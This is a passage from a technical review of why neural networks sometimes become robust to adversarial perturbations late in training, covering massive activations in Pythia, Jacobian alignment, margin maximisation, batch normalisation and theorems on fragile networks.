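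The experiment also can't show what happened during training, because a finished network may have come to rely on values that did not originally make it robust. Comparing networks trained with and without massive activations would be more informative, and suitable models already exist. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained language models with seven billion weights and found that an extra normalisation step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The model with the extra step also predicted text slightly better. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained with a different optimiser, that has none of the usual outliers. If massive activations are necessary for late robustness, models like these should be easier to attack than ordinary ones.

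### Robustness during the training of Pythia

The research group EleutherAI released 154 saved copies of each language model in its Pythia family, from step 0 to step 143,000 of training. In Pythia 1.4B, Fahradyan and colleagues tracked the three largest activations, local complexity, and robust accuracy, which is the accuracy of next-token predictions when AutoAttack perturbs the token embeddings. They found that as the activations grew, local complexity fell and robust accuracy rose, and they report the same trend in other sizes of Pythia.

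Robustness was low, at least in the smaller model. Pythia 160M kept only 6.64% of its predictions unchanged in the suppression experiment, apparently at a radius of 0.001. As with the small GPT of Humayun and colleagues, growth in the scale of the embeddings may explain part of the rise in robustness.

Quantities that all change steadily during training will appear related even if none causes the others. A layer-by-layer comparison would be more convincing, because massive activations develop differently across layers. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models (*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, 2025). Massive activations were absent at step 0. In the middle layers, the ratio usually kept rising until training ended, but in the first and last few layers it peaked within about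 60,000 steps and then declined. If massive activations drive region migration, local complexity in those outer layers should stop falling, or even rise, after the peak.

The activations also appear early. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the representations of the first token and the full stop were already much larger than those of other tokens after 5,000 steps, less than 4% of the way through training. Fahradyan and colleagues likewise found that region migration came relatively earlier in Pythia than in their smaller experiments, which makes any delay in robustness harder to see. They suggest that this is because Pythia's training set is much larger, since more data had made the effect appear earlier in previous work. They did not test this by training the same model on less text.

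The definition of delayed robustness also fits Pythia poorly. In the image experiments, robustness appeared long after interpolation. A language model trained on varied text never reaches interpolation, because the next word is often impossible to predict with certainty. Pythia 160M predicted only 41.21% of tokens correctly. Its robustness may improve during training, but there is no interpolation point from which to measure a delay.

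### Why this says little about adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt is text written to make a language model misbehave, for instance by giving instructions it should refuse to give. The attack on Pythia instead made tiny changes to the token embeddings, and the changed embeddings generally match no real token.

Replacing one real token with another usually requires a much larger change. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distances between all 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a small language model. In the ℓ∞ norm, the closest pair was 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour was 0.106. A radius of 0.001 is only a thirtieth of the smallest distance. Pythia's embeddings may have a different scale, but a model could withstand every perturbation within such a small radius and still change its answer when one word is replaced.

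The embedding attack is stronger in that it can alter every position at once. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) points out that a token substitution changes only one position. But an attacker who writes prompts can also rephrase the whole request or add new text, and no small radius around the original embeddings covers those changes.

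Even training against embedding attacks gives incomplete protection. *MixAT* (2025) tested language models trained this way against several kinds of adversarial prompt. For Zephyr-7B, the training reduced the success rate of one attack that adds an optimised string of tokens from 85% to between 5% and 12.5%. But at least one attack still succeeded on 67.5% to 70% of harmful requests, and on 82.5% for Llama3-8B. Some of the robustness carried over to real text, but an attacker who could try several methods would still usually succeed.

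In a more realistic test, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*) fine-tuned Pythia models to classify text and attacked them by adding ten optimised tokens to each input. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Massive activations generally grow with model size in Pythia, so if they protected against adversarial text, we would expect larger models to be more consistently robust. But larger models also differ in many other ways. Howe and colleagues tested only fully pretrained models, so their results don't show whether resistance to adversarial text improves late in pretraining.

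## Input gradients and margins as explanations

If massive activations make a network robust, they do so by keeping region boundaries away from its inputs. The flip-distance formula for an affine classifier doesn't involve those boundaries. It divides the gap between two scores by the size of that gap's gradient, so a network becomes harder to fool if the gradient shrinks or the gap grows. One explanation of late improvement is based on gradients and another on gaps.

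### Weight norm, sharpness and input gradients

A popular explanation of delayed generalisation is that it follows a fall in the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, argued that the falling norm works by making the network more robust. Their argument also involves sharpness, S, which measures how fast the training loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Formally, it is the sum of the eigenvalues of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. For a network that fits its training data exactly under the squared error, they show that

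average of ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ ‖W‖² · S / (smallest ‖xᵢ‖²)

The left side is the mean squared size of the Jacobian at the training inputs, and ‖W‖ is the weight norm. If the norm and the sharpness both become small enough, the Jacobian must be small too.

The inequality holds because the first layer multiplies inputs by weights. Let δ be the gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's weighted sums. The gradient with respect to the first-layer weights W has size ‖δ‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to the input x has size at most ‖W‖‖δ‖. The output can therefore be highly sensitive to the input only if the first-layer weights are large or the output is also highly sensitive to those weights. When the squared error is zero, S equals the mean squared size of the output's gradient with respect to all the weights.

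However, an upper limit on the input gradient can fall while the gradient stays the same. For example, the network f(x) = abx fits a single training example, x = 1 with a target of 1, whenever ab = 1. Its input gradient is then always 1. The squared norm and the sharpness are both a² + b², so the upper limit is (a² + b²)². This is about 10,000 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, and 4 when a = b = 1. Moving from the first pair of weights to the second would lower the limit by a factor of 2,500 without changing the function, and so without changing its robustness.

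To connect robustness with test accuracy, Tan and Huang reason that a network with a small gradient gives nearly the same scores at a training example and at a test example close to it. They define a distance

r = min{ 1, 1 / (2(G + K)) }

G² is the number of training examples, n, times the upper limit on the mean squared gradient, and K is an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change with the input. The theorem states that if at least a fraction p of the test examples lie within r of a training example, test accuracy is at least p. As the weight norm falls, r increases, which brings more test examples within range. The proof also requires each test example to have the same label as its neighbour, but the theorem omits this condition.

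The guarantee covers very little of the data in the paper's experiments. The distance r is never more than 1, and if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one MNIST pixel from black to white already moves the image by 1. Two people's handwritten digits usually differ by much more. With 1,000 training images and an upper limit of 1 on the mean squared gradient, r is at most 0.016. The guarantee covers even less of the modular addition data. The inputs are one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 in the position of the chosen number, so two different equations are at least √2 apart. Changing only one of the two numbers also always changes the answer. Most ReLU networks also have no finite K, because their gradients jump at region boundaries.

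Tan and Huang also plot a predicted accuracy curve that closely matches the sudden rise on modular addition. To derive it, they assume that the distances from test examples to training examples follow a half-normal distribution, and that the square root of the norm-sharpness product falls linearly with the logarithm of the step number. With the constants they chose, the formula gives an accuracy of 10% at step 5,000, 70% at step 6,800 and almost 100% at step 7,000. Because these constants determine when the jump occurs, the match doesn't show that the formula can predict such a curve, only that it can fit one.

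### Measurements and training with noise

The measurements are more persuasive than the theorem. Tan and Huang trained a three-layer ReLU network on MNIST and a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to the training inputs and measured the squared change in the outputs, which for small noise estimates the mean squared Jacobian in their inequality. This change shrank after training accuracy had reached 100%, and sharpness fell throughout training. But they did not test the networks against adversarial attacks, which are a much harsher test than random noise.

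They trained networks on noisy inputs to test whether robustness speeds up generalisation. The noise weakened as training accuracy rose, to a minimum standard deviation of 0.03 on MNIST and 0.4 in the transformer's embeddings. Test accuracy rose earlier than without noise on both tasks. They suggest that data augmentation, which also alters the training inputs, may explain why delayed generalisation is rare in ordinary training.

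On modular addition, the noise also changed what the network learned first. Without noise, the network often gave different answers to a + b and b + a after fitting the training data, even for training pairs, until it generalised. With noise, it gave the same answer to both almost as soon as it had fitted the training data. Penalising different outputs for the two orders sped up generalisation even more than noise did. This makes it harder to attribute faster generalisation to robustness alone, since a network can learn that order doesn't matter without becoming less sensitive to small perturbations.

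The weight norm is also an unreliable guide to when a network will generalise. Tan and Huang found that it usually began to fall before test accuracy rose, so they treat a falling norm as sufficient for generalisation but not necessary. The fall is easiest to explain when training includes weight decay. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves that gradient descent minimises the weight norm after memorisation while keeping the loss at zero, in the limit of very small learning rates and weight decay. Humayun and colleagues trained on photographs without weight decay, and weights then tend to grow under cross-entropy loss. A falling norm therefore probably doesn't explain the late rises in robustness they found on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

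### Jacobians that point along the input

Walker and colleagues look at the direction of the Jacobian as well as its size. They call a network Jacobian-aligned at an input x if its Jacobian there has the form

J = c·xᵀ

where c is a list with one number per class. Every row of J is then a multiple of x. For an image, this means that making the whole picture slightly brighter or darker changes the scores, but a small change at right angles to the picture has no effect.

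They prove in Theorem 2 that a piecewise affine network is Jacobian-aligned at every training example if it minimises the cross-entropy or squared error under two constraints at those examples. The squared size of the Jacobian J must not exceed a limit α, and the offset must be zero, so that the scores are Jx. These scores depend only on the part of each row of J that points along x. Any other part counts towards the limit without lowering the loss.

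For example, let x = (3, 4) and let the target score for the correct class be 1. The rows (1/3, 0) and (3/25, 4/25) both give that score. The second row points along x and has a squared length of 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the first. But if α is 0.2, both rows fit within the limit and reach zero squared error, so a row that minimizes the error doesn't have to be aligned with x. The proof assumes that the network reaches the limit. It does under cross-entropy, because lengthening an aligned row always lowers the loss, but under squared error the theorem needs a limit tight enough that the network has to reach it.

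Theorem 3 links alignment to robustness. If J has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single vector v, and the offset is again zero, then the scores depend on the input only through v · x. The answer changes when v · x changes sign. The shortest Euclidean perturbation that does this has length v · x / ‖v‖, which is largest when v points along x. For an ℓ∞ attack, the corresponding distance is v · x / ‖v‖₁. At x = (3, 4) the results are:

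| Direction of v | Euclidean flip distance | ℓ∞ flip distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), aligned | 5 | 3.57 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (2, −1) | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The aligned direction is best for Euclidean perturbations, as the theorem states, but the direction (0, 1) is better against an ℓ∞ attack. Nearly all the experiments on delayed robustness use ℓ∞ attacks, so the optimality result doesn't directly apply to them.

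The distances in the table also assume that the same affine function applies all the way to the point where the answer flips. A distance of 5 is the full length of x, so the attacker would have to erase the input. But if a training example from a different class lies at (4, 3), only 1.41 away, the answer must change somewhere between the two. At least one of them then has a true flip distance of 0.71 or less, even if both have perfectly aligned Jacobians. Alignment therefore guarantees robustness only within an input's linear region.

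Walker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Jacobian alignment causes grokking. They support the rank-one assumption with MNIST experiments in which the Jacobian's effective rank fell towards one during training. But Theorem 3 compares only networks with rank-one Jacobians and no offset, so it doesn't rule out a network becoming more robust in some other way.

A follow-up paper, *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026), drops the zero-offset assumption. Its first theorem limits the combined squared size of the Jacobian and the offset, and its second limits the offset difference between classes to λ times the size of the Jacobian difference. Without a limit of this kind, a constant function with the right answer would be infinitely robust.

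The 2026 paper also explicitly requires that training be able to change the loss on each example independently, and it defines "sparse" data by this condition. In its experiments, alignment fell with more data augmentation on MNIST and rose with network size on a fixed amount of CIFAR-10 data. Alignment may therefore partly reflect how far a network treats its training examples as separate templates, rather than whether it has found what the examples of a class have in common.

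### What GrokAlign does to training

GrokAlign is a penalty added to the loss, equal to a constant times an estimate of the Jacobian's average size at the training examples. It avoids the slack problem in Theorem 2 because a shorter row lowers the penalty even after the error reaches zero.

Calculating whole Jacobians takes a lot of compute, so Walker and colleagues usually track the sum of the rows, which they call the centroid, and measure the cosine of its angle with the input. This cosine can fail as a measure of alignment. With three classes, the optimum in Theorem 2 under cross-entropy has c proportional to (2, −1, −1). The rows then sum to zero, so a perfectly aligned network has no centroid direction to measure.

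The sequence of events is clearest in the artificial problem described earlier, in which the first two of 40,000 coordinates determine the label and the rest are noise. Centroid alignment changed little during memorisation and rose during generalisation. After a short plateau it rose again, as the network became resistant to the noise. The centroids grew longer at first, and weight decay shortened them only later. Adding GrokAlign made the network robust much earlier.

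Full alignment can't explain the robustness in this experiment, though. The irrelevant coordinates alone have a length of about 10, and the whole input has a length of 10.1, so a fully aligned Jacobian would point almost entirely along the noise and the network would respond strongly to it again. If the network ignored the noise, its Jacobian would be confined to the first two, informative coordinates, and its cosine with the input could be at most 0.14. The observed rise in alignment may be a sign that the network had started to use the informative coordinates.

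The GrokAlign experiments on MNIST measured how long networks with enlarged initial weights took to reach 85% test accuracy, averaged over ten random starting points. Compared with weight decay alone, adding GrokAlign cut the number of steps by a factor of 7.56 and the running time by a factor of more than six with cross-entropy. With squared error, the factors were 1.69 and 1.46. A version of Tan and Huang's noise training reduced the steps by a factor of 1.32 with cross-entropy, but it took almost twice as long to run and left alignment almost unchanged. In a separate run, a modified penalty that kept the average Jacobian size near 5 prevented generalisation.

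These results concern delayed generalisation, and they don't separate the effect of alignment from that of a smaller Jacobian. Even with GrokAlign, the most closely aligned rows had average cosines of only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with less than 0.3 in the baseline. The CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier did measure robustness to attacks. With weight decay alone, centroid alignment stayed low and robustness declined, while GrokAlign raised both. But GrokAlign's penalty directly makes the scores less sensitive to the input, which could improve robustness without changing the direction of the Jacobian's rows.

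GrokAlign did not speed up generalisation in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Earlier work found that such transformers learn an algorithm that relies on a particular structure in the embeddings. The embeddings had less of this structure with GrokAlign, so the penalty may have pushed the network towards ordinary classification instead. When the embeddings were held fixed, so that the network could not build that structure, it generalised earlier with GrokAlign than with weight decay alone.

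### Why margins keep growing

The second explanation concerns the gap between the correct score and the best wrong score, also called the margin. A larger margin means little if it comes only from larger weights, so for a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, researchers divide it by a matching power of the weight norm:

normalised margin = smallest margin on the training set / ‖W‖ᴸ

This ratio grows only if the network separates its training examples more efficiently for weights of a given size.

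Training with cross-entropy keeps changing the weights after every training example is classified correctly. For a confident classifier, an example with margin q contributes to the gradient in proportion to about e^(−q). If two examples of similar length have margins of 5 and 6 in a linear classifier, the first contributes about 2.7 times as much as the second. If the weights grow tenfold, the margins become 50 and 60, and the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. Almost all of the gradient then comes from the examples closest to the decision boundary, so training turns the weights in the direction that improves those examples' margins.

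Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that a linear classifier trained in this way approaches the direction with the largest possible normalised margin, provided that some linear classifier can separate the data. After t steps the weights are approximately

w(t) ≈ ŵ · log t

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The logarithm arises because each additional unit of margin makes the gradient about 2.7 times smaller, so the next unit takes about 2.7 times as long. The distance from the largest normalised margin shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. Halving it can therefore mean going from 1,000 steps to a million, while the loss falls a thousandfold.

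A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 illustrates the slow improvement. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%, although the norm of the last layer's weights grew from 20.3 to 27.5. Validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because the larger weights made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. A network can thus keep changing while its test error stays nearly flat.

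Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to deep homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without biases, where scaling all the weights by a factor scales the outputs by a fixed power of that factor. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. They prove this by separating the growth of the weight vector from its change of direction and showing that the smoothed margin rises whenever the direction changes. The smoothed margin approaches the true normalised margin as training continues.

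The theorem for deep networks is weaker than the linear one. The weights approach directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a largest margin, but need not reach the largest margin overall. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Soudry and colleagues also found that, in a small linear example, Adam did not approach the Euclidean maximum-margin solution even after two million passes. Humayun and colleagues used Adam in all their main experiments, so neither theorem applies directly to those experiments.

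### An earlier observation of late robustness

Lyu and Li also tested whether longer training makes a network more robust, more than four years before the paper on delayed robustness. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with stochastic gradient descent and almost no biases. To overcome the slow growth of the margin, they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. They saved the network five times, always after it had fitted the training data:

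| Passes through the data | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000565 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000950 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

They attacked each copy with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes the answer. On test images, the five copies were almost indistinguishable at radii below about 0.2. At larger radii, robust accuracy rose with each copy up to the fourth. The fifth copy was clearly more robust than the first, but at some radii it was little or no better than the fourth.

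This matches the pattern of network A, in which robustness improves long after test accuracy has levelled off. One kind of gradient masking is also unlikely here. A training loss of 10⁻⁸⁸² corresponds to a typical score gap of about 2,000, at which a 32-bit attack based on cross-entropy would receive a gradient of zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this problem because it uses the scores themselves. Lyu and Li also varied the attack's settings, and the order of the curves stayed the same.

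The experiment is only a partial early demonstration of delayed robustness, because the five copies don't show when the main rise began and the learning-rate schedule was unusual. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. This was still higher than in the third copy, so ordinary training may produce part of the same gain, but very slowly.

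Nor did robustness keep pace with the margin, which grew 21-fold between the first and last copies. A margin limits how easily an attacker can change the answer only in combination with a limit on how steeply the scores respond to the input:

distance to a wrong answer ≥ normalised margin / β

Here β is the greatest slope of the normalised network. Lyu and Li suggest that β, measured near the data, may also have changed during training. If it rose, it would have cancelled part of the gain. The guarantee is very loose. Even with β equal to 1, the largest margin in their table guarantees robustness only to perturbations shorter than 0.0012.

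### How to tell the explanations apart

The gradient and margin explanations agree more than they appear to. Under squared error, a network that fits its data has a margin near 1, so weight decay can raise the normalised margin only by shrinking the weights. If the norm of a four-layer network falls from 10 to 5 while the margin stays at 1, the normalised margin rises 16-fold. Under cross-entropy without weight decay, the norm grows, but the margin grows fast enough to raise the normalised margin too. Musat's problem of fitting the data with the smallest weights is therefore closely related to Lyu and Li's problem of giving every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest weights.

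A result of this kind can also explain a long delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Lyu and colleagues that homogeneous networks with large initial weights and small weight decay first memorise their data in a nearly linear way, then switch sharply to margin maximisation. However, the image networks in which only robustness came late had ordinary initial weights, so the proof doesn't settle why their robustness was delayed.

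Both explanations are compatible with region migration. Walker and colleagues observed that as centroids became aligned, linear regions flattened around inputs of the same class, and they connect this with region boundaries moving away from the data. Margin maximisation requires only that the network classify the training set correctly, whatever the labels mean, which fits the finding of Humayun and colleagues that migration also occurs with random labels.

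But the explanations differ about what makes the distance to a wrong answer grow. Suppose that, early in training, the flip-distance formula gives 0.10 for an image but a strong attack succeeds at 0.02, because the network becomes much steeper once the perturbation crosses a few region boundaries. Later the attack needs 0.08. There are at least two ways to get there:

| Stage of training | Flip distance from the formula | Smallest successful attack |
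|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Late, if the boundaries have moved away | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Late, if the gap has grown relative to its gradient | 0.40 | 0.08 |

If region migration is responsible, the formula becomes more accurate, because the affine function at the image holds over a longer distance. If gradients or margins are responsible, the formula's value rises. For an ℓ∞ attack, the formula requires the ℓ1 norm of the gap's gradient, which can't be calculated from the Jacobian's overall size or the cosine with the input.

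At least in homogeneous networks, one can separate the gradient and margin explanations by dividing both the gap and its gradient by ‖W‖ᴸ, then checking whether the normalised gap rises or the normalised gradient falls. Both measurements are necessary because robustness can improve without a fall in the average slope, as it did in Patel and Montúfar's MNIST runs with standard initial weights.

Interventions would be stronger evidence than measurements from a single run. Lyu and Li's learning-rate schedule speeds up margin growth, so if margins cause the late rise in robustness, it should bring that rise forward by a similar amount. Applying a Jacobian penalty only after test accuracy has settled would test the gradient explanation. In both experiments, counting the boundaries that an attack crosses would show whether region migration happens before the gain in robustness or at the same time.

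## Cases in which longer training does not bring robustness

Longer training does not always make a network more robust, although it should if region boundaries keep moving away from the data or normalised margins keep growing. Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, suppresses delayed robustness. For some kinds of data, researchers have proved that ordinary training approaches a network that small perturbations can fool. Networks trained on adversarial examples often lose robustness when training continues.

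### Adding batch normalisation

Humayun and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with the convolutional network, changing only the addition of batch normalisation after every convolution, and the late rise in robust accuracy disappeared. They also added batch normalisation to the ResNet18. They report that in both networks the rise does not occur or comes much later, which leaves open whether a longer run would have shown it.

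With batch normalisation, the first descent in local complexity also disappeared. Complexity near the data climbed steadily to higher values than in the network without batch normalisation, and eventually fell by less. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the whole of ImageNet, complexity at 1,000 test images kept rising, with no sign of region migration. This result concerns region boundaries, so it is only indirect evidence about adversarial robustness.

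### Why the boundaries stay near the data

Let s be a neuron's weighted sum for one example. Batch normalisation replaces it by

γ · (s − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s over the current batch, and training adjusts γ and β along with the weights. Standard software starts with γ = 1 and β = 0, so the neuron at first switches on or off exactly where s equals the batch mean. An example's distance from that boundary is |s − μ| / ‖w‖, and the mean squared distance over the batch is σ² / ‖w‖². The mean of a set of numbers has a smaller average squared difference from them than any other value does. No parallel boundary is therefore closer to the batch in mean squared distance.

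Suppose a batch has three examples with weighted sums 1, 2 and 6, and ‖w‖ is 1. Their mean is 3.

| Where the neuron switches | Distances of the three examples | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3, the batch mean | 2, 1, 3 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 2 | 5.7 |
| 0, with no normalisation and a bias of 0 | 1, 2, 6 | 13.7 |
| −7, with no normalisation and a bias of 7 | 8, 9, 13 | 104.7 |

Without batch normalisation, training can move the boundary away from all three examples by raising the bias. With batch normalisation, adding 7 to every weighted sum also adds 7 to the mean, and subtracting the mean cancels the change. Similarly, if a massive activation gives one coordinate the same enormous value for every example, it shifts all the weighted sums equally, and batch normalisation removes the shift, leaving only the differences between examples.

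Humayun and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Balestriero and Baraniuk that batch normalisation puts the boundaries in each layer as close as possible to the training data, measured by mean squared distance. A boundary can meet this condition and still be far from every example. If half the examples have weighted sums near −5 and the other half near 5, the mean is 0 and the boundary is about 5 away from every example. It lies between the two groups, which is where region migration would put it if the groups were different classes. Centring does guarantee that the boundary has examples from the batch on both sides.

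Even that guarantee holds only while β is zero, and the paper's distance formulas omit β. With this learned shift included, the neuron switches at μ − βσ/γ. In the example above, σ is 2.16, so β = 2 and γ = 1 would move the boundary from 3 to −1.3. All three examples would then lie on the same side, and the mean squared distance would rise from 4.7 to 23.3. A network with batch normalisation can therefore move its boundaries off the data, but only through β, because changing the overall level of the weighted sums has no effect. This is at least as consistent with robustness appearing after a long delay as with it never appearing.

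These experiments fit the theory that region migration causes late robustness, which predicts that a component that holds boundaries near the data should prevent the late rise, as batch normalisation did. But besides centring the neurons, batch normalisation divides by σ, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten leaves its output unchanged. This alters how weight norms, score gaps and effective step sizes develop over a long run. Freezing μ and σ once the network has interpolated its training data would be one way to separate these influences. Batch normalisation would then be an ordinary affine operation, and shifts in the weighted sums would move examples relative to the boundaries again. If centring is the obstacle, robustness should start to rise some time after the freeze.

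### Layer normalisation and common image networks

Layer normalisation did not prevent the late rise in the transformers of Fahradyan and colleagues. This may be because it computes its mean and standard deviation from the coordinates of a single example's representation, so it can't place a neuron's boundary in the middle of a batch.

Layer normalisation does not bring a neuron's boundary back when it lies beyond every representation the neuron could receive. Before any learned rescaling, normalisation gives a representation with 256 coordinates a length of about 16, so a neuron whose weights have length 1 has a weighted sum between −16 and 16. If its bias is 20, the neuron is on for every input, and its boundary is at least 4 away from any representation it could receive.

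The only direct evidence on late robustness in standard ResNets, which contain batch normalisation, is unfavourable. It comes from one group, because Fahradyan and colleagues didn't retest batch normalisation. Unmodified vision transformers could become robust late in training, but the evidence for them covers only very small perturbations.

Transformers and ResNets also differ in many ways besides normalisation. A cleaner comparison would be to train the same ResNet18 with no normalisation, with batch normalisation and with layer normalisation, and attack all three in the same way.

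### A larger margin with less robustness

Batch normalisation might only slow the process down, but a more basic problem is that training may be heading towards a fragile network. By Lyu and Li's theorem, long training favours a large normalised margin, and for a linear classifier a larger margin means greater robustness. But Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that a large margin and robustness can conflict in a network with one hidden layer.

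A small example from their paper shows the conflict. Suppose there are 784 training images of 784 pixels each, and every image has a single bright pixel of value 28 in a different place. An image belongs to the positive class if its bright pixel is among the first 392 positions, and to the negative class otherwise. Two networks, each with one hidden neuron per pixel, classify all the images correctly. Each network's output is the sum of the neurons for the positive class minus the sum of those for the negative class.

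| | With negative biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the neuron for pixel value v | ReLU(v/14 − 1) | ReLU(v/28) |
| Score on every training image | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 1,572 | 785 |
| Smallest Euclidean perturbation that flips the answer | 14 | 1.4 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that flips the answer | 14 | 0.07 |

Both networks have a margin of 1, but the network without biases achieves it with half the squared norm, so its normalised margin is larger. Yet it is far more fragile. At each training image, 783 of its 784 neurons are exactly at their switching point. An attacker who brightens all 392 pixels of the opposite class by 0.07 turns on 392 neurons, and their small outputs add up to nearly 1. In the network with biases, those neurons stay off until a pixel passes 14.

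In the fragile network, 783 linear-region boundaries pass through every training image, while in the robust network all the boundaries lie at a distance of 14 from the images. Margin maximisation favours the fragile network because the robust one needs large biases, which add to the norm. Region migration would produce a network closer to the robust one.

### When training provably ends in a fragile network

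The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers two-layer ReLU networks that distinguish two classes. Training is by gradient flow and uses the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) or a similar exponential loss. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, the conclusion holds for any initial weights and any number of neurons. The training data must meet these conditions:

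- Every input has length √d, where d is the number of coordinates.
- Each class makes up at least a fixed share of the examples.
- The number of examples m is at most (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)), where p is the largest inner product between two inputs, ignoring its sign. The inputs must therefore be few and nearly at right angles to one another.

In the limit of long training, a single perturbation with a length of order √(d/m) changes the network's answer on every training example when it is added to examples of one class and subtracted from those of the other. Yet some two-layer network classifies the same examples correctly and withstands any perturbation with a length up to a fixed fraction of √d.

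That theorem concerns training points, so the networks it covers may not have learned anything general. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to networks that do generalize. Its data come from k clusters. Each cluster has a mean of length √d, random noise around that mean and a single label, and the means of different clusters are nearly orthogonal. The training set may be much larger than d, but it must contain at least about k(ln d)² examples, enough to include some from every cluster.

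The limiting network provably classifies new examples almost perfectly, but when both classes have a fair share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) in length flips its answers on almost all of those examples. A robust network again exists, and flipping its answers takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. It has one neuron for each cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off for inputs from other clusters. A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the closest training example, would also be robust if the clusters were tight enough.

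The same harmful perturbation works against every network that satisfies the conditions, because it depends only on the cluster means and their labels. Longer training can't fix this for data like these, because it brings the network closer to the fragile limit.

### How the activation function matters

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, give exact distances for an idealised version of this problem, with K clusters whose centres are orthogonal unit vectors. They argue that the neurons of an ordinary ReLU network come to point along the average of all the clusters in a class. The positive score is then the sum of the input's overlaps with the positive centres, and the negative score is the same sum for the negative centres. Perturbations of length about 1/√K can make such a network fail.

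With 100 clusters, 50 in each class, an input at a positive centre has a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 0. The attacker lowers the input's overlap with every positive centre and raises its overlap with every negative centre, each by 0.01. Each score changes by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so both become 0.5. The perturbation has a length of only 0.01 × √100 = 0.1.

Min and Vidal propose a different activation function that multiplies a ReLU neuron's output by a power of the cosine between its weights and the input, so neurons that match an input poorly contribute very little. If each neuron points at one cluster and the output grows with the cube of the overlap, the same attack lowers the positive score only to 0.99³ ≈ 0.97, and the 50 negative overlaps of 0.01 together contribute 0.00005. An attack needs a radius of about 0.71 to fool this network, regardless of the number of clusters.

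Min and Vidal prove the robustness of both networks, but they only conjecture that training finds them. The conjecture assumes small initial weights, tight clusters, many neurons and long training. They support it with a preliminary analysis and experiments, and report that their activation function makes shallow networks much more robust on real datasets. If they are right, the fragility comes from the combination of the data and the network's design, so a result for two-layer ReLU networks doesn't automatically extend to a deep convolutional network or a transformer.

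### Do the experiments meet the assumptions?

The experiments on delayed robustness don't closely match the assumptions of these theorems. They used more than two classes, Adam instead of gradient flow, and mostly networks with many more than two layers. They also trained the fully connected MNIST networks with squared error, which none of these theorems covers.

The data also fail to meet the conditions of the theorem by Vardi and colleagues. Even if all the images were exactly orthogonal, the theorem would apply to at most 261 training examples for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST runs used 1,000 images, and the full CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000. An extension of the theorem allows larger training sets if few examples have exactly the smallest margin, but those examples must still be nearly orthogonal.

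Frei and colleagues allow many more examples, but with ten clusters and almost no noise, their condition requires the cosine between any two cluster means to be below about 0.01. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are far from orthogonal, and even two images of uniformly random pixels have a cosine of about 0.75. Subtracting the average image would lower the cosines, but probably not to 0.01 for every pair of clusters.

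Vardi and colleagues found that the theorem's conclusion can hold even when the theorem doesn't apply. They trained networks on random points on a sphere with random labels, using up to d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 in 1,000 dimensions. They raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps and stopped only when the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still flipped the predicted label of every example on the margin, and in all the larger datasets at least 92% of examples were on the margin. Changing the number of neurons from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

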